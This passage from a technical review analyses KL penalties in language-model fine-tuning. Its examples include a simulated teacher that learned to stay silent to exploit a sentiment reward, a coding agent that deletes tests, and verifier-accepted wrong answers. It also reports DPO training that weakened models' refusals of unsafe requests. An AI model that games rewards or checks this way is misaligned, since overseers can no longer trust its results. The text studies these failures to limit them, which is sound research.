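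The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per unit of KL. Once the agent found a strategy with enough reward, the penalty no longer mattered, and a penalty heavy enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They therefore gave it a fixed KL budget for the whole episode. At each token, the network set what share of the remaining budget to use, and the software mixed the network's preferred distribution with Mixtral's until the divergence matched that amount.

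With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the sentiment model rated its empty replies as neutral (0.5). Empty turns use few tokens, so many more of them fit into an episode, and the teacher switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, because after several silent exchanges Mixtral also predicted more silence. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the teacher to change the spacing or make every turn empty, but it used nearly the whole budget to move in the same direction.

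GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that each teacher won, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Question | 20-nat agent vs base model | 10-nat agent vs base model | 20-nat agent vs 10-nat agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which teacher is better? | 11.3% vs 88.7% (±3.6) | 15.3% vs 84.7% (±4.1) | 17.7% vs 82.3% (±4.3) |
| Which is more complex or unpredictable? | 4.0% vs 96.0% (±2.2) | 29.0% vs 71.0% (±5.1) | 14.3% vs 85.7% (±4.0) |

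The larger KL budget made the teacher both worse and simpler. The results come from three runs with each budget. The researchers discarded a fourth run with the smaller budget because its agent had earned much less reward, so the table covers only agents that optimised successfully and doesn't show how often training succeeds.

The agent may also have moved further from real teachers than from Mixtral, the model that imitates them. If a policy always does something that the base policy does with probability p, its KL divergence from the base policy is at least ln(1/p). Under a limit of 10 nats, p must therefore be at least e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers repeatedly say nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent is more than 10 nats from real teachers but within 10 nats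 of Mixtral.

This argument is rough because nobody counted such conversations, and the figure of 1 in 22,000 assumes that the agent falls into the pattern in nearly every episode. If it did so in only half of them, p could be as low as 1 in 2 billion under the same limit, and real teachers might well be silent that often. The 10-nat agent was silent only part of the time, so the calculation suggests a gap between Mixtral and real teachers but doesn't measure it.

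The experiment gives good evidence that an imitator assigns some probability to simple, non-human behaviour and that reinforcement learning can amplify this behaviour while incurring only a small KL penalty. It does not test whether pursuing reward is itself simple. Silence probably earned close to the highest reward available, but silence is simple in itself, and the best behaviour under a different reward might have been complicated. The researchers acknowledge this. They also did not compare familiar with unfamiliar situations, so the claim that the problem is worst in unfamiliar ones rests on the theory.

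### Total divergence and divergence per token

The researchers then doubled the episode to 512 tokens and trained the agents further with the same total budgets. Although this halved the divergence per token, empty replies were about as frequent as before with the 10-nat budget and more frequent with the 20-nat budget. The switch uses some of the budget only once, and in a longer episode more of the conversation comes after the switch.

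The agent with 10 nats for 256 tokens and the agent with 20 nats for 512 have the same average divergence, 0.039 nats per token, yet the second is silent more often. The average is even less informative for an agent that works through 100,000 tokens. A limit of 0.039 nats per token would allow it 3,900 nats in total, while a switch that adds 20 nats would raise its average by only 0.0002. That rise is too small to notice against the ordinary variation per token, so the switch is much easier to see in the total.

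In RLHF, the penalties on individual tokens normally add up over the answer. But the total penalty for a switch stays the same as the episode gets longer, while the reward for it can keep growing, as it did for the silent teacher. The weight on the penalty may also be tiny. According to *ARMOR* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-R1 used 0.001. At that weight, a 20-nat switch would lower the total training reward by 0.02.

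*ARMOR* also describes further training of a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a penalty for deviating from its best checkpoint so far. At a weight of 1.0, the penalty discouraged all deviations equally, including useful ones.

A commenter in the forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suspects that KL penalties act mainly on sentences, keeping the text natural but hardly limiting long-term plans. A model could then write elegant paragraphs that lead up to blatant reward hacking. The silent teacher partly fits this view. Its plan incurred little penalty once it was under way, but its text was far from natural. In the discussion of Cohen's paper, another reader suggested, as an idea to test, applying the penalty at several scales, to a summary of the conversation as well as to its tokens. A summary saying that the teacher never spoke should be improbable.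 The reader noted that a penalty toward the true demonstrator would cover every scale automatically.

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models had a KL penalty toward a predictive base policy. Developers have since begun to drop the penalty, a change that *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) traces to DAPO, a 2025 training method. Their argument still applies wherever developers rely on a model that imitates people to keep an agent's behaviour close to what a person would do.

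### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference. Their replacement comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which describes an imitator designed to underestimate probabilities.

1. The imitator ranks its hypotheses about the demonstrator by their current weight.
2. It keeps every hypothesis whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more of them.
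3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining hypotheses gives it.
4. These probabilities add up to less than 1 if the hypotheses disagree. With the leftover probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

In the coin example, suppose the remaining hypotheses are that the demonstrator never calls heads and that the demonstrator calls heads 1% of the time. The imitator calls tails 99% of the time, asks for help 1% of the time, and never calls heads. Any agent that might call heads therefore has an infinite KL divergence from the imitator, its reference.

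As long as the true demonstrator is among the remaining hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. An agent's divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so limiting divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the demonstrator. To keep the true demonstrator in the set forever with a probability of at least 1 − δ, designers have to set α below δ times the demonstrator's starting weight. If that weight is one in a million, 99% confidence requires an α below 10^(−8).

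The imitator asks for help less often over time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, over an infinite lifetime, is finite. They also simulated the imitation of a travel agency employee who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator had about half a million hypotheses about the employee's choices, and α was 10^(−14). Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, no client left, and the imitator asked for help 487 times per run on average. Clients wanted a recommendation in about three-eighths of the steps, so it asked in roughly 4% of those steps.

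The proof guarantees far less than this. If all the hypotheses start with equal weight, its limit on that sum is about 2 × 10^50, which is too large to help predict a run of 32,768 steps. The proof also assumes that the imitator's hypotheses include the true demonstrator from the start, which they won't when the demonstrator is a real person. Designers have to estimate the demonstrator's starting weight to set α, and the paper gives no general method for doing so.

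The pessimistic imitator has further drawbacks as a reference for reinforcement learning. When its hypotheses differ widely, there may be no action within the KL limit, in which case the agent has to stop and wait for a person. The imitator's caution also rules out some unfamiliar actions that would have been better than anything a person would do. Above all, nobody has a practical version for large language models, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They think several separately trained models might stand in for the hypotheses, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe could happen, because the models might all miss the same possibility.

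### Imitators that are too sure of themselves

Robotics research gives some support to their caution about using several models. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied neural networks that imitate an expert by predicting a normal distribution over movements. In states that the expert never visited, the predicted variance shrank almost to zero, when it should have grown. The networks therefore ruled out nearly every movement in those states, which is the opposite of Solomonoff's mistake.

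The penalty mainly produces false alarms, in which a small difference from the imitator gets a large penalty. Suppose the agent's and the imitator's movements have the same standard deviation, but their averages differ by 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.5 nats if the standard deviation is 0.1, but 50 nats if it is 0.01. When Rudner and colleagues reduced the variance of an imitator's predictions without changing their average, the KL term and the training gradients increased greatly, and learning slowed down or became unstable.

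An overconfident imitator can also make the penalty miss deviations from human behaviour. If the imitator confidently predicts a harmful action in an unfamiliar state, an agent that copies the action has a KL divergence near zero. Rudner and colleagues saw a mild form of this, in which the penalty pushed agents to copy poor actions in states away from the expert's data.

They replaced the neural network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. In a task where a simulated hand opens a door, they compared references that made the same average predictions and differed only in how they estimated uncertainty. Agents succeeded nearly 100% of the time with the Gaussian process and at most 20% with the others, which included groups of separately trained networks. Setting a minimum variance of about 0.01 did not solve the problem either.

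This is strong evidence that an imitator's uncertainty matters as well as its best guess. But the fix has a safety drawback, because a reference that is very uncertain in new situations lets the agent do almost anything there with little penalty. This freedom helps a simulated hand explore, but it is also the freedom that Theorem 1 describes. The pessimistic imitator avoids both mistakes by asking for help when it is uncertain, if someone is there to answer.

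### Newer ways to defer, abstain or be pessimistic

A later approach to unfamiliar situations is to have the agent ask a mentor for help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can approach its mentor's performance while asking less and less often, even when some mistakes are permanent. The agent asks when its current state is unlike any it has seen with the mentor's guidance. This requires a measure of similarity between states, and the agent must be able to apply what it learned in one state to others nearby. Progress can be very slow when states have many dimensions. With ten, the guarantee's growth rate means that a million times as many steps only roughly halves the upper bound on average loss per step.

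Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe an agent that uses no KL penalty. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of −L, a very large loss. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose. If its expected total reward, suitably averaged over time, falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own reward-seeking never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has done so. Theorem 1 relies on events of this kind. The agent still needs safe mentors, and, like Solomonoff induction, it cannot be computed exactly.

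*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a more practical method, which combines several existing models without needing to know which of them are safe. The method draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability that each model assigns to it. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of them all, where s is the number of models the designers assume are safe. For example, if two models assign an answer probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001, and s is 1, the method accepts that answer about 2% of the time. If it has accepted nothing after R attempts, it declines to answer.

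The chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average for the s safest models. But even harmless models often give very different probabilities to the same long answer, so the method may often decline to answer. Models that learned from similar human text could also share a fault. For example, if a silent teacher were as easy for all of them to predict as it was for Mixtral, they would all give silence a high probability.

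Designers can also build the pessimism into the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a way to fine-tune a reward model to be pessimistic. Policies trained with the original reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but those trained with the pessimistic version did better without the penalty, and performed well despite diverging far from the base policy, which is the imitator here.

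## KL penalties when the base policy is faulty or keeps moving

A base policy may also already do what the designers want to prevent. It is then a contaminated reference, and a policy that copies it has a KL divergence of zero, as with the coding agent whose base policy deleted tests half the time. A sound reference can also become contaminated if developers replace it during training with the policy they have trained so far.

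### How much hacking a KL limit allows

Suppose the base policy hacks at rate b and the trained policy at rate h. Sorting all answers into two groups, hacks and everything else, never increases the divergence between two policies. A limit of ε on the full divergence therefore implies

h · ln(h/b) + (1 − h) · ln((1 − h)/(1 − b)) ≤ ε

A policy can reach this bound by multiplying the probability of every hack by one factor and the probability of every other answer by a second factor. Solving for h with a limit of 0.1 nats gives the following ranges.

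| Base policy's hacking rate | Lowest rate allowed | Highest rate allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 8% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 26% |
| 30% | 11% | 51% |

When the base policy hacks 1% of the time, the limit keeps the trained policy's hacking to about 8%. When the base rate is 30%, the trained policy can keep hacking at that rate with zero KL divergence. The limit also stops it from improving much, since reducing hacking from 30% to 1% would require a divergence of 0.31 nats. A looser limit allows that reduction, but it soon allows much more hacking too. At 4.6 nats, a policy whose base hacks 1% of the time can hack every time, and the silent teacher's limit was 10 or 20 nats.

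With a fixed penalty weight λ, by contrast, the best policy multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(reward/λ). Suppose a verifier, a program that checks answers, gives a reward of 1 to every correct answer and to some wrong ones (hacks). Correct answers and hacks then get the same multiplier, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the base policy for any λ.

For example, suppose the base policy gives a correct answer 40% of the time, a hack 10% and a rejected answer 50%. At λ = 0.3, the best policy gives them 77%, 19% and 3% of the time. Hacking has nearly doubled, but hacks still make up one in five accepted answers. Lowering λ removes the remaining rejected answers and raising it brings them back, but the share of hacks among accepted answers stays the same.

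### When the penalty preserves errors that training would remove

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested how far actual training departs from this formula. They used a task small enough that they could compute every probability exactly. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters multiplied two digits from 2 to 9, which gives 64 prompts, and answered with one of 100 two-digit strings. For each prompt, the verifier accepted the correct product and one designated wrong string.

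The researchers varied how many prompts shared the same wrong string, from one to all 64, while keeping the number of accepted errors constant. They also deliberately contaminated the base model by making these wrong strings 3% of its training target. The base model started at 44% accuracy, and hacks made up about 13% of its accepted answers, averaged over prompts.

When the verifier accepted each wrong string on only one prompt, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty cut the hack share from about 13% to 2.5%. Rejections on other prompts also worked against hacks, because all prompts use the same network. When the verifier rejects a string on 63 prompts, training makes that string less likely on the remaining one too. When Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the network, the hack share still fell about as low, and it no longer depended on how many prompts shared the error.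 With one wrong string per prompt, the effect of sharing a network showed only in the odds of a hack against a correct answer, which fell further by a factor of about 2.7 (a geometric average over prompts).

Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.3 undid the improvement. The hack share returned to its starting level and accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821, averaged over ten runs. Most of the loss occurred because the penalty held the ratio of hacks to correct answers at the base model's level. A policy with that ratio would be right only about 87% of the time even if the verifier accepted all its answers. The other five percentage points or so were lost to answers that the verifier rejected but the policy kept producing because of the penalty.

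The KL penalty helps when the base model's mix of answers is better than the one training would reach without the penalty. This was the case when all 64 prompts accepted the same wrong string, so no rejection made that string less likely. GRPO without a penalty then raised the share of hacks by 66 percentage points on average, and returning to the base model's 13% would have been a large improvement.

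A designer would have to know which of these situations applies before choosing λ, and that can depend on small details such as the learning rate. With the Adam optimiser, training at the two largest learning rates amplified even the errors that training at smaller rates had suppressed. The model is also tiny, and its hacks were planted rather than discovered. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a KL penalty can preserve errors, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how often this happens in large language models.

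Developers who track hacking by pooling all accepted answers can also see the share of hacks rise when it is constant on every prompt, and wrongly conclude that the mix of answers is getting worse. The pooled share can rise because training raises acceptance most on the prompts where the model was weakest, and hacks are often most common there. In this environment, that effect alone would raise the pooled share by almost six percentage points.

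### Why the training record cannot settle the matter

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse the same kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and ask when hacks become a larger share of accepted answers. Let C, H and R be the directions in which to change the model's parameters so as to raise the log probability of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers respectively. If q is the current hack share, it grows exactly when

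(H − C) · (C − R) + q · ‖H − C‖² > 0

The term with q is never negative. It arises because hacks already in use earn reward and so reinforce themselves. The other term is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct ones. If it is negative enough, it reverses the growth.

A contaminated starting point not only passes hacks on to the policy but can also affect whether further training makes its answers more or less correct. In one simulation, Moya and colleagues started with hacks as 10%, 30% or 50% of accepted answers. Correctness rose throughout at 10%, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell from the start at 50%. The verifier's reward rose in all three cases.

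They also prove that no one can identify the accepted errors from anything recorded during such training. If the verifier accepts two answers, A and B, one correct and the other a hack, it gives the same rewards whichever one is the hack. The prompts, answers, gradients and probabilities in the log are therefore the same in both cases. Any update that makes B rarer without making A rarer is right if B is the hack and wrong if A is.

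A KL penalty uses only the two policies' probabilities, so it also cannot guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. The proof covers the worst case, in which the base policy gives no information about which answers are correct. If designers have checked that their base policy rarely hacks, the penalty can help, but the protection comes from that check, which supplies information the verifier's rewards lack.

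To remedy this, Moya and colleagues propose auditing some accepted answers for actual correctness. They adjust each training update to make the hacks found by the audit less likely, and remove the part of the adjustment that would change how fast the verifier's reward rises. Any probability that hacks lose then goes to correct answers.

They tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits but errors earlier in the sequence. The model first learned from a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With audits of a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% were correct.

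If the starting model reproduced its training mixture on every prompt, the best policy under any KL penalty would be right at most half the time. That is well above 2.2% but well below 95.2%, so in this case a KL penalty toward a contaminated model would limit the damage but not undo it.

### A sound base policy and harmful fine-tuning

When the base policy is sound, staying close to it should prevent new faults. A hard test of this is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave broadly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes how a safety-trained model that learns to write insecure code may then give harmful answers to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored". The effect varies across questions. One possible cause is that the new training overwrites part of the earlier safety training.

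*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2026) tests several defences a company could use when customers fine-tune its models. One adds a KL penalty toward the original model, with a weight of 0.1, to the usual training loss. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. Another model then judged Qwen's answers to general questions and to new questions from the training domain. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

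| Fine-tuning data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Same domain, no penalty | Same domain, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty removed 90% to 92% of the broad misalignment on every dataset, but the remaining rate was still far above the original model's 0.08%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern held across four datasets, and a 32-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

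The researchers computed the KL divergence only on the fine-tuning examples, so the penalty never compared the two models on the general questions where the broad harm appeared, and could in principle have missed it. Here, limiting changes on the training examples also limited changes elsewhere, apparently because the two occurred together. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* found that narrow fine-tuning shifted the models' activations in similar directions on training prompts and on unrelated ones, which may explain this link.

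Even on the fine-tuning examples, the penalty discourages useful changes as well as harmful ones. Kaczér and colleagues measured this effect on three harmless tasks. In the first, the model had to simplify algebraic expressions in which symbols such as + and × had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the versions with altered symbols, but with the KL penalty the model scored 0% or 1%, no better than before training.

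The penalty did no such damage on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The model scored 0% before training, 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 44.6% after fine-tuning with the penalty. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a smaller model's score rose from 66% to 91% without the penalty and to 88% with it. The algebra task may have been so much harder because it contradicted something the model was already sure of. If so, a penalty would block corrections of confident mistakes more than it blocks new knowledge.

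Adding safe examples to the training data worked better overall than the KL penalty. Kaczér and colleagues picked answers that an aligned model found much more probable than deliberately misaligned models did, and left out refusals. With an extra 5% of such data, broad misalignment was between 0.3% and 1.5%, and the model still learned the altered algebra. Unlike the KL penalty, this method also draws on behaviour outside the fine-tuning domain.

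The protection from a KL penalty may also be temporary. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that the penalty suppresses emergent misalignment, but that the broad misbehaviour returns after very little training without it. Soligo's team had also found that broad misalignment requires a smaller change to the model's parameters than narrow misalignment and is a more stable result of training. The penalty thus seems to keep the model in a state that ordinary training soon changes. A company that relies on it would need to apply it in every later round of fine-tuning, including any by customers.

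The speed of such reversals is hard to measure, however. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once, but most of this effect reflected a difference in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the same models misaligned and aligned again. Findings about how quickly misalignment disappears or returns may therefore depend partly on superficial features of the data.

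### References that move during training

Some developers replace the reference during training. In a reference reset, they use a copy of the current policy as the new reference and continue training. The original purpose was to stop the KL term from dominating the reward once the policy had moved far from its starting point.

The formula for the best policy shows what this does to the total drift. Let π₀ be the original policy and r the proxy reward. If training reaches the optimum in each stage, then, apart from rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one:

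- After the first stage, π₁ = π₀ · exp(r/λ).
- After a reset and a second stage, π₂ = π₁ · exp(r/λ) = π₀ · exp(2r/λ).
- After k stages, πₖ = π₀ · exp(kr/λ).

The last expression is also the optimum of a single stage with weight λ/k, so ten stages at a weight of 1 end at the same policy as one stage at 0.1. With enough stages, the penalty in effect disappears.

The earlier coding agent illustrates this. Its rewards are the same as before, its original deletion rate is 10%, and the penalty weight is 1 in every stage.

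| Stage | Deletion rate at the end | KL from that stage's reference | KL from the original policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.019 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 86% | 0.011 | 1.58 |

No stage diverges from its own reference by more than about 0.02 nats. The ten stages add up to only 0.15 nats, a tenth of the actual divergence from the original policy, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Each reset also builds the latest level of hacking into a reference that was originally sound, so the agent is no longer penalised for hacking at that level. After the fifth reset, it can delete tests 45% of the time with zero penalty.

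### Experiments in which resets helped

This derivation covers the proxy reward and does not show what happens to the true reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports experiments in which resets raised the true reward, as estimated by a larger "gold" reward model. The task was to summarise Reddit posts. The table gives each trained model's win rate against reference summaries.

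| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets seem to do more than weaken the penalty. For Pythia 1B, none of the fixed weights that the researchers tried worked as well as resets. Lowering the weight step by step while keeping the original reference helped, but less than resets did. At a point where the runs with and without resets had similar proxy rewards, the run with resets had a clearly higher gold reward.

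The researchers' explanation is that a long stage lets training settle where small changes to the model hardly affect its reward. They argue that the reward model is more accurate there, and the reward model's measured errors did fall late in each stage. A reset then lets the policy improve further from a point where the reward model is more reliable, while the new reference keeps the policy nearby.

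The runs with resets used heavier penalty weights than those without. For Pythia 1B, the researchers tried weights from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets and from 0.03 to 0.08 without. The heavier weights offset much of the extra drift from resets, so the experiments do not show that resets are harmless when a developer leaves the weight unchanged.

The benefit was also less clear on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. With the smallest model, resets won 17.4% of comparisons and a fixed reference won 16.9%. The figures were 27.1% and 27.6% with the middle model, and 49.2% and 52.8% with the largest. In two more runs of the whole procedure with the middle model, resets did worse in one and better in the other.

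Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, applied the idea to preference training, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They updated the reference in two ways. A hard update replaces the reference with the current policy at fixed intervals. A soft update blends the two models' parameters after every step, for instance 60% from the current policy and 40% from the old reference. If the policy changes steadily, that blend keeps the reference only a step or two behind it, so the comparison barely depends on where training began.

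Updating the reference improved results on general benchmarks. With standard preference training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model won 18.2% of comparisons. It won 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard ones. But the update interval mattered. On a dialogue task, a smaller model with hard updates every 64 steps lost to the standard method by 51.0% to 29.6%, while updates every 512 steps gave a modest advantage. On Reddit summaries, *Gradient Regularization* found little difference between updated and fixed references in preference training.

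Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared models at equal KL divergence from the original policy. At larger divergences, models trained with updated references scored better than those from standard training on qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and harmlessness. They also reached their best scores further from the original policy. Moving away from that policy was therefore not harmful in itself, and a developer who insisted on a small total divergence would have missed these improvements.

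All these tests measured average quality, as judged by another model. None checked whether a rare or hidden fault had entered the reference and stayed there. A developer who uses a moving reference can also log divergence from a frozen copy of the original model. In the coding example, that divergence would be 1.58 nats, compared with 0.011 from the current reference. The developer still couldn't tell from the log whether the change was an improvement.

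## Preference training that sees only the gap between two answers

Even with a sound, fixed reference, training can miss a harmful change if it compares only two answers with that reference. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works this way. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler alternative to RLHF. DPO trains the policy on a fixed dataset of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

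### How DPO turns a KL penalty into a gap

The method starts from the KL-penalised objective of the earlier sections, with the penalty weight written as β instead of λ.

1. The best policy is again π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(reward/β) / Z for each answer y, where π_ref is the reference policy and the constant Z makes the probabilities sum to one.
2. Solving this for the reward gives β · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · ln Z. The log-ratio of an answer's new probability to its reference probability therefore gives its reward, up to a constant.
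3. Under the Bradley–Terry model of choice, a person prefers answer w to answer l with probability σ(reward of w − reward of l), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels.
4. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising

loss = −ln σ( β · [ ln(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − ln(π(l)/π_ref(l)) ] )

The cancellation saves DPO a lot of computation, because computing Z would mean summing over every possible answer. But it also removes the only term that involved the other answers.

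Suppose the preferred and rejected answers both start with a probability of 0.10. The table shows two ways training could change these probabilities, with β = 0.1.

| | Start | Both fall | Preferred rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of preferred answer | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Probability of rejected answer | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Probability of all other answers | 0.80 | 0.945 | 0.45 |
| Log-ratio of preferred answer | 0 | −0.69 | 1.61 |
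| Log-ratio of rejected answer | 0 | −3.00 | −0.69 |
| Gap between log-ratios | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.585 |

The loss improves equally in both cases. When both answers fall, 0.145 of probability moves to answers the loss doesn't measure. These could be rewordings of the preferred answer or answers much worse than the rejected one.

### Training a model to refuse

Razin, Malladi and colleagues studied this effect in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log probability of the preferred answers falls even though the loss improves. Displacement is benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

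In their smallest test, they trained a model on a single prompt with one-word answers. The prompt asked whether the model would make a statement, for example that the ends justify the means. When DPO trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to 0.01 at some point during training. In all eight stable runs, "Yes" was among the three words that had gained the most probability after five steps, with an average gain of 0.40. By step 25, however, "Yes" had left the top three, and a lower-case "no" had gained 0.90.

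The safety experiment used unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench and two models that already refused most of them. Each model wrote two answers to every request. A judge model marked each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both answers were refusals or neither was, a general reward model picked the better one. Both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the requests.

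One pass of DPO over the training requests reduced Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on them from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on requests held back for testing. Llama had twice refused to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after training on data that included that pair of refusals.

Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between helpfulness and safety cannot explain the fall. This is strong evidence that the loss can improve while the behaviour it is meant to train gets worse. The size of the effect is less certain, because Razin and colleagues chose the highest learning rate that still lowered the loss, and a lower rate might do less damage.

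### Predicting which pairs do the damage

Razin and colleagues trace the effect to pairs whose answers look alike to the model. Let A be the sum of the final layer's activations over the preferred answer and B the sum over the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

CHES = A·B − A·A

The update that favours the preferred answer raises its log probability by an amount that grows with A·A, where A and B are the activations for the preferred and rejected answers. The update against the rejected answer also lowers the preferred answer's log probability, by an amount that grows with A·B. If the activations are similar, the second effect can be larger than the first, making the preferred answer less likely overall. The derivation is heavily simplified because it treats activations as free parameters and covers only the immediate effect of an update.

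The CHES score still predicted well in practice. The researchers ranked the pairs in two standard datasets by score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and trained on each group separately. In every model tested on UltraFeedback, one of the two datasets, groups with higher scores showed a worse change in the preferred answers' log probability. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict this change.

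The safety experiment used only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, about 18 out of 370. Training on these pairs raised the refusal rates. Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards a high probability for the preferred answer also raised them, but by less. A third remedy used new pairs, each with a refusal and a harmful answer that people had labelled. The table gives the average change in the preferred answer's log probability, in nats.

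| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO on the 5% with the lowest scores | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO with the added term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |

With filtering, the preferred refusals still became far less probable, yet the models refused more often, so the probability must have moved largely to other refusals. A developer who logs only the preferred answer's probability cannot tell benign from catastrophic displacement, and has to read or classify what the model writes.

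### The fault lies in the subtraction

In the two-answer example, the reference sets the zero point correctly. The log-ratios of −0.69 and −3.00 show that both answers have become less likely. Subtracting one from the other removes their shared fall, so the harm is a missed deviation.

A KL divergence from the same reference, taken over all answers, would reflect the change. The divergence is 0.11 nats if the lost probability of 0.145 spreads over the other answers in proportion to their probabilities, and 0.68 nats if it all goes to one harmful answer whose probability started at 0.001. DPO's loss is 0.585 in both cases.

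A different reference wouldn't help either. For a single pair, DPO changes the model in the direction that raises ln π(w) − ln π(l), and the reference affects only the size of the step. Some methods, such as SimPO, drop the reference and train on the gap between the two answers' log probabilities. Razin and colleagues extend their analysis to these methods.

DPO would inherit the full KL penalty if the dataset linked every possible answer to every other, because the gaps would then determine all the probabilities. But real datasets usually have only two answers per prompt. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyse the case where no answer appears in more than one pair and each answer has its own adjustable parameter. They prove that the loss reaches its minimum whenever the rejected answers' probabilities go to zero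 and the preferred ones stay above zero, however slightly. Nearly all the probability can then go to answers that never appeared in training. A larger β slows the approach to such a policy but doesn't rule it out. The proof describes what the loss allows rather than what usually happens, because real networks share parameters between answers and their training stops early.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026). They prove that DPO's loss also follows from a different objective, whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. In the example, the two answers in the dataset contribute 0.05 · ln 0.5 + 0.005 · ln 0.05 = −0.050 to the KL divergence. Only the other answers make the full sum positive, so without them the penalty becomes a small bonus for making both answers rarer. The best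 policies under this objective give each answer in the dataset at most 37% of its reference probability, if some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward.

### When both answers should fall

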